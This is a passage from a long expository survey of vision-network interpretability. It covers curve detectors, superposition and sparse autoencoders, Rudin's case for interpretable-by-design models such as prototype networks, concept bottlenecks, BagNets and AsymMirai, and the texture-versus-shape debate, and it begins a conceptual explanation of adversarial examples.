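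Some of the evidence concerns what the units respond to. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the program rewarded variety. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit gradually stopped responding and the next became active. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness had little effect on activation, but tiny changes in a curve's angle or bend sometimes changed it a lot, so "detects curves" is only an approximate description.

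Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the units. The images he labelled as curves mostly had high activations. Strong activations are rare, though, and the researchers estimated that clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. When they visualised what had activated the unit in such images, they often found a faint curve. Their explanation is plausible, but the check relies on feature visualisation too, so it isn't fully independent.

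The weights provide a different kind of evidence. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights are positive where a simpler detector's direction matches the curve's direction at that point, and negative where it is the opposite. The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect.

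Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the natural units work. On drawn curves of many sizes and directions, the artificial units responded approximately as the natural ones did. This is the best evidence for the account, because a plausible but wrong account would probably not have produced a working copy. The test doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the artificial units replaced its own.

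The researchers had expected to need a week to understand the curve detectors and spent months on them. But they said that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that a picture and some example photographs are usually enough to show the main function of a group of units. For a medical network, however, the basics may not be enough, because a developer might need to find a rare second cause of activation.

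### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units have more than one function, and researchers call them polysemantic. One example is the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from its pictures that it detects cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no subtle property in common. Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret because, if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single set of weights represents 25 possible relations.

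Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects only cars, but the next layer spreads "car" over several units that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition. The proposed cause is that the network has more features to represent than units.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has four units and represents each feature by activating two of them. There are six such pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each unit takes part in three. A unit in the next layer can still detect the feature that uses units 1 and 2 by computing $\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 1)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their activations. The result is 1 for that feature and 0 for any of the other five. This fails when two features occur together, because units 1 and 2 plus units 3 and 4 give the same activations as units 1 and 3 plus units 2 and 4. This ambiguity therefore matters little if the features that share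 units, such as cars and dogs, seldom appear in the same place.

### Separating the features again

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to look for the combinations instead of the units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to do this. It describes the activations $x$ of a layer as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present and $b$ is a constant. There are more directions than units. Training lowers the error of this description plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert$, which favours using few features at a time. In the example with four units, the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) would cost 2 (times $\lambda$) if the autoencoder described them as two separate units, and about 1.4 if it had learned the pair as a single direction. It therefore tends to learn the pair.

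Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the first five layers that Olah's team had studied, with two to eight times as many features as units. One feature detected a gradual change in brightness, although the team had been unable to categorise the unit most involved in it. The autoencoder also found new curve detectors, which filled several gaps in the range of directions that the ten original units covered. Months of work on single units had therefore missed part of the best-studied group in the network.

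Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it into a detector for each direction and a third feature that still responded to both. With a heavier penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error, which is reasonable given what people already knew about curve detectors. For an unfamiliar feature, a researcher would have much less reason to prefer one penalty to another. Gorton called the paper a very early report and relied on examples instead of a systematic count.

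Hu and colleagues generalize the objection, writing that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. They cite research from 2026 in which separately trained autoencoders learned different individual features, although the larger groups of directions these features spanned were reproducible. This resembles Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which different models fit the same data equally well but imply different explanations of it. The features can still be useful, since Gorton's autoencoder also recovered the curve detectors that people already knew about. But a developer who finds a "hospital marking" feature should check that it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained, and that removing it changes the answer.

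Someone must also name the features by looking at images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the use of sparse autoencoders on vision models is still limited, and criticise both usual ways of interpreting the features. Synthesised images may look unnatural. Real photographs chosen because they activate a feature above a cut-off tend to lie just above it, so a slightly different cut-off can change what the feature seems to mean. The researchers instead generate natural-looking images and gradually favour those that activate the feature more, without using a cut-off. They tested this method on DINOv3, a large vision model.

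### Whether a short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that this work can ever produce an understanding of the whole network. In their view, people understand a system when they have a compact description of it that works. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go, where people can write down a few good rules but the many others still matter a great deal.

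Lillicrap and Kording think recognising images is more like Go. Researchers have compressed ImageNet networks, but not easily below about 100,000 numbers, which people still can't interpret. Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the world is full of arbitrary detail. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no short rule implies all of this. A network that recognises thousands of things has to store such details. People can briefly describe how the network came about by giving its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), loss, learning rule and data. The first three fit into a few pages of code.

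Lillicrap and Kording also propose a test of whether people really understand trained networks, which is whether they could write one directly in a higher-level language, without training it. *Curve Circuits* later did this for ten units. Lillicrap and Kording would presumably reply that curves are among the few simple things a vision network detects. They accept that understanding a whole ImageNet network may one day be possible. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) is more hopeful and suggests looking for essential properties shared by the sets of weights that work well.

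Lillicrap and Kording's argument is convincing for a complete description of a network, but people often want to explain much less. Bau and colleagues needed only 20 of 512 units to preserve most of a network's ability to recognise ski resorts. Knowing the architecture, data and learning rule can also fail to show what a network relies on. Pomerleau knew all three for his driving network, but still had to look at its weights to find out that it steered by the grass.

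Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic. They point to progress of five kinds:

- simplified networks whose training people can solve exactly
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide layers, that are easier to analyse
- simple laws, for example for how test performance changes with scale
- theories of training settings such as the step size
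- behaviour that recurs across many different networks.

Some researchers want a theory that predicts a network's overall quantities from first principles, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording had considered the same comparison for brains and rejected it because brain cells, unlike the atoms in a gas, may not be interchangeable.

Both could be right, because they try to explain different things. A law might accurately predict a network's error rate even if the network's units all differ, but it would not show whether a particular unit detects grass. Simon and colleagues don't aim to describe every detail. They compare their theory to physics and the study of features and circuits to biology, and expect each to help the other. They also focus on the training process, as Lillicrap and Kording recommended. If they succeed, designers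 will need less trial and error, but explaining a network's answer about one patient's scan will still require studying its features and circuits.

### How much of a network people have explained

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". Even for the curve detectors, they did not know what many of the smaller weights did. Four years later, Gorton's work still covered only early layers.

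Newer methods search for circuits automatically. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) reports circuits that causally affect a model's output, and edits them to defend the model against images altered to fool it. Andrade and Konkle (2025) asked whether a convolutional network needs all its connections to recognise one category. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* compared the circuits for different categories and found overlaps from under 1% to over 99%.

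But finding a circuit is much easier than explaining it. In a network as large as the 2012 winner, a circuit with just 1% of the weights would contain 600,000 of them. Workers could describe 882 (64%) of the 1,376 convolutional units in the scene network that Bau and colleagues dissected, but a description of what activates a unit doesn't explain how the network computes that activation. The account that researchers checked by building a replacement covers only ten units in one layer of InceptionV1.

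## The case for networks whose reasons can be read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for serious decisions people should build networks that need no separate explanation instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She calls such models interpretable by design, meaning that the quantities a person reads as reasons are the ones that determine the answer. The approach is appealing because it avoids the slow work of reconstructing a trained network, but it is less clear how much accuracy it loses and how much of the network a person can read.

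### Why Rudin would stop explaining opaque models

One of Rudin's main arguments in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. She uses the term for a second model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first one's computation perfectly, the two would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

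An explanation can also match a model's answers but give the wrong reasons. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple equation to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case the equation would predict the scores well but misdescribe how COMPAS computes them.

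The logical point is convincing when a second model stands in for the first, but it is weaker against a partial description, which can leave things out without being false. For example, Bau and colleagues' finding that 20 units account for most of a network's ability to recognise ski resorts is incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

Rudin also says that people usually assume a loss of accuracy instead of measuring it. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped far more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data. In records from Broward County, Florida, three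 rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

All of these examples use records with named entries. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains on images, and her reason for expecting readable models to match them there is more speculative. It relies on Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data about equally well. When this happens, she argues, at least one of them is probably readable. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, includes the complaint that most people never try to find one.

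Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She admits that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time to build, and that a rule applied too broadly could keep companies out of areas where they would do some good.

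### Comparing parts of an image with stored examples

Rudin's own group built one of the best-known readable designs for images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, describe a prototype network, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a list of several hundred numbers.
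2. The network stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length, which the training program copied from one cell of a training photograph of that species.
3. For each prototype, the program finds the cell with the smallest squared distance $d^2$ from it and computes a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and one of 0.02 gives about 3.9.
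4. The program multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

The network compares patches of a photograph with stored patches, called prototypes. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 for similarity to a prototype of a head, and its wing scored 4.4 for similarity to a prototype of a wing. A user can see both pairs of patches and check how the scores add up. Training encourages the network to represent each photograph so that at least one patch is close to a prototype of its own species and no patch is close to a prototype of another. Some prototypes turned out to be patches of background, but the program can remove these automatically.

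The convolutional layers, which nobody can read, still determine which patches count as similar. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, object that two patches can have similar lists of numbers without sharing anything a person would recognise. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, also notes that some matched patches don't look alike to people. Even when they do, it may be unclear whether the colour or the shape produced the similarity score.

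The highlighted patch may also be misleading, because the numbers in a cell can depend on pixels well outside it. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a test in which researchers alter only the pixels outside the patch and measure whether the highlight moves, the similarity falls or the answer changes. If the score for a "head" falls when only the background has changed, the score depended on more than the head.

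Rudin's group has replied to the complaint about unclear matches. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but differ in shape, the user can infer that colour matters. They report accuracy comparable to earlier prototype networks. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds a separate method that explains the prototypes after training. That may well help users, but it brings back the post hoc explanation that prototype networks were meant to make unnecessary.

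### Predicting named concepts first

A doctor might prefer reasons in medical terms. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two stages. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, and the second predicts the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In the medical example, $x$ is a knee X-ray, $\hat{c}$ holds ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $\hat{y}$ is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists have to do more work because the training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the severity, but new images need no labels.

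The user can correct the concepts as well as read them. Suppose the second stage computes severity as 0.7 times the score for narrowing plus 0.5 times the score for bone spurs. With scores of 2 and 1, the severity is 1.9. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.4. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's predicted scores with the radiologists' labels. Correcting two findings per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

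Two parts of this model remain opaque. The first stage is an ordinary convolutional network, so nobody can say how it detects a bone spur. For the knees, the second stage was also a small neural network. Koh and colleagues tried replacing it with a simple weighted sum, which is easier to read, but corrections then helped less, and they could not say why.

Another difficulty is leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond the concept. The first stage outputs a number such as 0.62 rather than a yes or no. A radiologist may see no meaningful difference between 0.62 and 0.64 for "bone spur", but the second stage may have learned to treat that difference as a sign of something else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy. If the best possible prediction from the true concepts is right 80% of the time and the model is right 88%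 of the time, the extra 8 points must come from information beyond the concepts.

Leakage makes corrections unreliable, since replacing 0.64 with a true value of 1 also erases the hidden information. Koh and colleagues saw this in a knee model trained with little weight on getting the concepts right, where correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse. One remedy is to train the second stage on the true concepts, so it never learns to use the extra information. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the error was 24.0% with this method and 19.9% when they trained both stages together. Some of the accuracy gained by joint training may therefore come from leakage.

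*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, pointing out that forcing a model to use only the listed concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. If the list omits something important, that information has to reach the label by another route. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on pictures of robots, using a list that left out the shape of the feet, which the label depended on. Three designs could pass extra information around the list, but none did better than an ordinary network, even after the other concepts were perfectly corrected. So letting information around the list makes the reasons less complete and doesn't reliably restore accuracy.

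### Adding up the evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge's BagNet classifies an image from small patches, without stored examples or named concepts. They built it by replacing many of the 3-by-3 filters in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with 1-by-1 filters. As a result, each list of numbers near the end of the network depends on a patch of at most 33 by 33 pixels. The program computes a score for every class from each patch separately, averages the scores over all patches and applies softmax.

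The patch scores in a BagNet's heatmap add up to the class score, and each depends only on its own patch, so the heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer. A class activation map also adds up to the class score, but each of its cells can depend on much of the image. BagNets ignore how the patches are arranged, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

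The top-5 error on ImageNet was 12.4% with patches of 33 pixels. It was 19.5% with patches of 17 pixels, about the same as the error of the design that won in 2012. VGG-16, a widely used opaque network, had an error of 9.9%.

The patches showed that the network relied on some odd cues. It often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold up the fish they have caught. It recognised book jackets mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites that had writing on them. The user still has to work out what a patch shows, because nobody can read how the network turns its 33 by 33 pixels into a score.

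The design suits diseases that appear as small spots. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet to find diabetic eye disease, with a penalty that pushes the scores of uninformative patches towards zero. Its accuracy was 90.6%, comparable to that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Three eye specialists marked the lesions in 65 images, and 96% of the regions the network highlighted contained a marked lesion. The network missed 29% of the images with disease, but the task included the earliest stage, so many of these would have been hard for a specialist too.

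### What the designs cost in accuracy

In a fair comparison, the readable and opaque networks use the same data and, as far as possible, the same convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy, except in the knee row, which gives the typical error in grades, so lower is better there. VGG and ResNet are families of standard networks, and the number after each name is how many layers the network has.

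| Readable design | Task | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes on VGG-19 (Chen and colleagues) | Bird species | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Prototypes on ResNet-152 (Chen and colleagues) | Bird species | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Concepts, joint training (Koh and colleagues) | Bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concepts, joint training (Koh and colleagues) | Knee arthritis | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Built-in heatmap on VGG-16 (Berens) | Diabetic eye disease | 91.5% | 90.7% |
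| Built-in heatmap on ResNet-50 (Berens) | Pneumonia | 94.2% | 95.3% |

The readable design scored higher in three of these six comparisons and was never more than 3.5 points behind. This supports Rudin's claim that a large loss is not inevitable, but several of the results need qualifying.

Chen and colleagues also combined three prototype networks and reached 84.8% accuracy on the birds, close to the best opaque networks. But a user would then have 30 prototypes to consider for each species, and combining networks gave them an advantage over the single opaque networks in the table.

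The concept models learned from extra labels that the opaque networks never received. Koh and colleagues also trained a network on the concept labels without requiring it to base its answer on them. It was 83.8% accurate on the birds, so the bottleneck itself lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, rather than the 2.4 points found by comparison with the opaque network. On the knees, the concept model was still very slightly ahead.

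The heatmap results come from *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025), which replaces the end of an ordinary network with a layer that maps the evidence for each class and then averages each map. For ResNet-50, this is the same arithmetic in a different order, as it was for class activation maps, so there was little reason to expect a loss of accuracy. For the same reason, the user gains little more than a map of where the evidence lies, and each cell of that map depends on much of the image.

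Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues found a larger loss in performance in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (September 2026). They studied seven tasks on microscope slides of tissue, using large pretrained image models and a vocabulary of 989 pathology terms. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model with the concepts built in had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the best opaque model. They call the difference small, but it means that the model with built-in concepts ranked about 10 pairs in 100 wrongly, compared with 4 for the opaque model.

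Their results also show that readable reasons can be poor. They compared each model's explanations with what pathologists already know about the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. One design measured how similar each piece of tissue was to all 989 terms and based its answer on those similarities. Its explanations scored 0.11, only slightly above the 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. Describing each piece with only about 25 terms raised the score to 0.47. A post hoc method scored 0.50, and it explained a classifier nearly as accurate as the best opaque one. This counts against Rudin's view that people should avoid post hoc explanations, although matching what pathologists know is not quite the same as accurately describing how the network reached its answer.

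### Mirai and AsymMirai

Rudin's group also tested her claim on an opaque medical model that other researchers had found useful. Mirai predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. Its makers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients. It passes four images, two of each breast, through a convolutional network and then through a transformer. Jon Donnelly, who led the group's study, said that "no one knew how it made its decisions".

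In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) gave Mirai mirrored images, so that a patient's two breasts looked identical. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained a lesion that needed attention, so it evidently relied on differences between the breasts.

They built a simpler model around this finding. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's convolutional layers but drops the transformer. It lines up the two breasts, measures how much the layers' outputs differ at each location and finds the small window with the largest difference. It does this for both viewing angles and averages the two results to get the risk score. A radiologist can see each window as a box on the mammogram and know exactly where the score came from, but can't tell what difference the filters found there.

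| Cancer within | AsymMirai (AUC) | Mirai (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Both models scored the same women, and direct comparisons found statistically significant differences between them, although Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the margins of error overlap. A difference of 0.05 is also large in this field. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* cites a study in which the five-year AUC was 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical risk model. The studies used different patients, so the comparison is rough, but AsymMirai seems to lose much of Mirai's advantage over Tyrer-Cuzick.

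AsymMirai doesn't fully explain Mirai either. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain Mirai's answer where the two models disagree. Rudin's objection to imitations also applies to AsymMirai if anyone uses it to explain Mirai rather than to replace it.

The box did make some mistakes easy to recognise. One woman had implants in both breasts, but one of the images left out an implant. AsymMirai scored this as a difference between the breasts and rated her risk as moderate. A radiologist who saw the box could have dismissed the result, but Mirai correctly rated her risk as low. In two other cases both models were wrong, and only AsymMirai's output hinted at the cause.

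AsymMirai also did much better when it highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings, with a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 women. This consistency can't be checked with Mirai. The AUC is uncertain, though, because only five of the 549 women with such consistent results developed cancer.

Other researchers have since used the finding to build new models. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) adds the measure of difference to a larger network that analyzes a woman's repeated screenings. *Mammo-FM* (2025) rebuilds AsymMirai on a newer mammography model and trains it partly to imitate Mirai's predictions.

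### When a readable model harms patients

London warned that preferring a less accurate model harms patients. Rudin's proposed rule is consistent with this warning because it would forbid an opaque model only where an equally accurate readable one exists. London and Rudin differ mainly over how often such a readable model exists. One seems to exist for knee arthritis and diabetic eye disease, but not yet for breast cancer risk.

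London's warning applies when the readable model is less accurate on the patients it will serve. A gap on the developers' own test images may not be a good guide to that. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind during the test. The ordinary network had been more accurate on the original photographs, but its error on the new images was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the concept model. Koh and colleagues caution that the result depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test. The accuracy of medical models can also vary a great deal between places. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai scored 0.76 to 0.81, on a scale similar to AUC, in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for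 predicting breast cancer risk* reports a score of only 0.63 in Mexican women.

How people use a network's answer also matters. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a clinic that used Mirai's scores only to select women for a faster work-up, not to interpret their mammograms. A less accurate ranking would leave more women with cancer waiting, and an explanation would do little for them. London's warning applies fully here, but less where a radiologist makes the final decision and can use the reasons to catch errors, provided that this prevents more harm than the lower accuracy causes.

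The loss could be greatest where the useful sign has no name, as in Vedaldi's mammogram example. A strict concept bottleneck can't use a sign that isn't on its list. Rudin replies that a readable model might find the same hidden pattern as an opaque one. Prototypes and BagNets don't need a name for the pattern, and AsymMirai recovered part of what Mirai had learned. Rudin's weaker rule would be useful here, because a hospital can't tell whether London's warning applies until someone has built the readable alternative and measured the gap.

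## Which features convolutional networks use

Rudin hopes that a readable model could find the same hidden pattern as an opaque one. This helps only if people can understand the pattern once they see it, and heatmaps, feature visualisations and circuits depend on the same assumption. Explaining networks is laborious but possible if they mostly use features like fur, wheels and red spots. But if they also use patterns that people can't see, an explanation in familiar terms will leave those patterns out, and people will have to rely more on testing.

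### A cat with an elephant's skin

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets classified ImageNet photographs fairly well from small patches while ignoring how the patches were arranged. This cast doubt on the usual expectation that a network assembles edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which category a network chooses when an object's shape suggests one and its texture another.

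The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as cats, bottles and trucks. They used only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer to redraw objects with the textures of other categories, which produced 1,280 images. A ResNet-50 labelled one of these, a cat with the skin of an elephant, "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%.

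Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet (the 2012 winner) | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
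| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this preference came from the networks' design or their training data by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, a ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after training on the ordinary photographs. The same design can therefore learn either preference. A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs by relying on texture, so training on them does little to push it toward other features.

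The repainting seems to have removed most of the local clues. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on the repainted version. Networks trained on repainted images also handled nearly every distortion the researchers tried better, except blurring. Training on both versions and then again on the ordinary one raised ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92.9% to 93.3%.

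### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to several details of this experiment. The "textures" often contained colours and pieces of shape; the one for "bottle", for example, was a picture of many bottles side by side. The texture also filled the background, so it took up more of the image than the object did. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

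*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the second objection. It reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images had. This change to the images can't have improved the networks' ability to recognize shape, so the score partly measures how much texture the image contains.

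Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, instead of using images with conflicting cues. They then tested 20 people and a range of networks to measure how much of their original accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into 9 square pieces and shuffled them to disrupt the overall shape, or into 36 pieces to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey.

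| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture and lost most of it without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. With better training, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy when they disrupted local shape, so this dependence isn't fixed either.

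The shuffled pieces were about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches with which a BagNet does well on ImageNet. Patches that small therefore contain enough information to classify most photographs, but an ordinary ResNet-50 needs more than that. Part of its drop in accuracy may come from the false edges that shuffling creates where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their filter leaves some texture behind.

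### Why the two designs can disagree

Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, whereas Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses without a cue. Even a very simple network can follow texture in every conflict and still be able to classify every ordinary photograph without it. Suppose a network adds up points from texture and shape. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, texture gives "cat" 4 points, shape gives it 3, and no other class gets more than 2. Without the texture, "cat" still scores highest, with 3 points. But if the cat has an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 4 points and "cat" only 3, so the network answers "elephant".

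Comparing the losses from two different operations is also difficult, because shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more of the picture than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

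$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, blurring the images reduced the accuracy of all five convolutional networks more than bending the shapes did. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the networks depend more on texture after all.

However, they had also replaced both of Burgert and colleagues' operations, bending the image instead of shuffling it and using a plain blur instead of the edge-preserving filter. At one typical setting, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, before the damage was matched. Plain blurring also weakens shape. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved about 66% of an image's edge structure, compared with 80% for their filter. So the new result may be due as much to the choice of operations as to the common scale.

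In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with the conflicting images, as people often disagreed about what the textures were. They also object to reporting only a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made separate, clean images of shapes and textures and scored each answer by where the right label ranked among all the classes, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. On this test, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting images. But Kim and colleagues had picked ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, so the balance may partly reflect their selection.

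Whether convolutional networks rely more on texture or shape depends on the training, the images, their subject matter and the method of measurement, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that networks see texture and people see shape. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on satellite and aerial images, removing texture reduced performance much more than it had with everyday photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of their medical collections, though not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. A developer therefore can't assume that a network for skin lesions uses the same cues as one for dogs.

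This is fairly good news for people who want explanations, because a person can recognise fur, the outline of an ear and the colour of a lesion. But an experiment like this can only detect a network's dependence on cues that somebody thought to remove.

### Changes that nobody can see

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Unlike the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, it still looks like an ordinary photograph to a person. A program makes one by adjusting the pixels in gradient steps, as in activation maximisation, but it starts from a photograph, targets a chosen wrong label and keeps the total change below a small limit.

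Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the score per pixel, but 15 in total. A real network responds to changes this small in nearly the same way.

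Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as bugs, meaning accidental weaknesses that better training would remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the changes alter something that really does help to predict the label. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives each image a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

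$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all images. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst small change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

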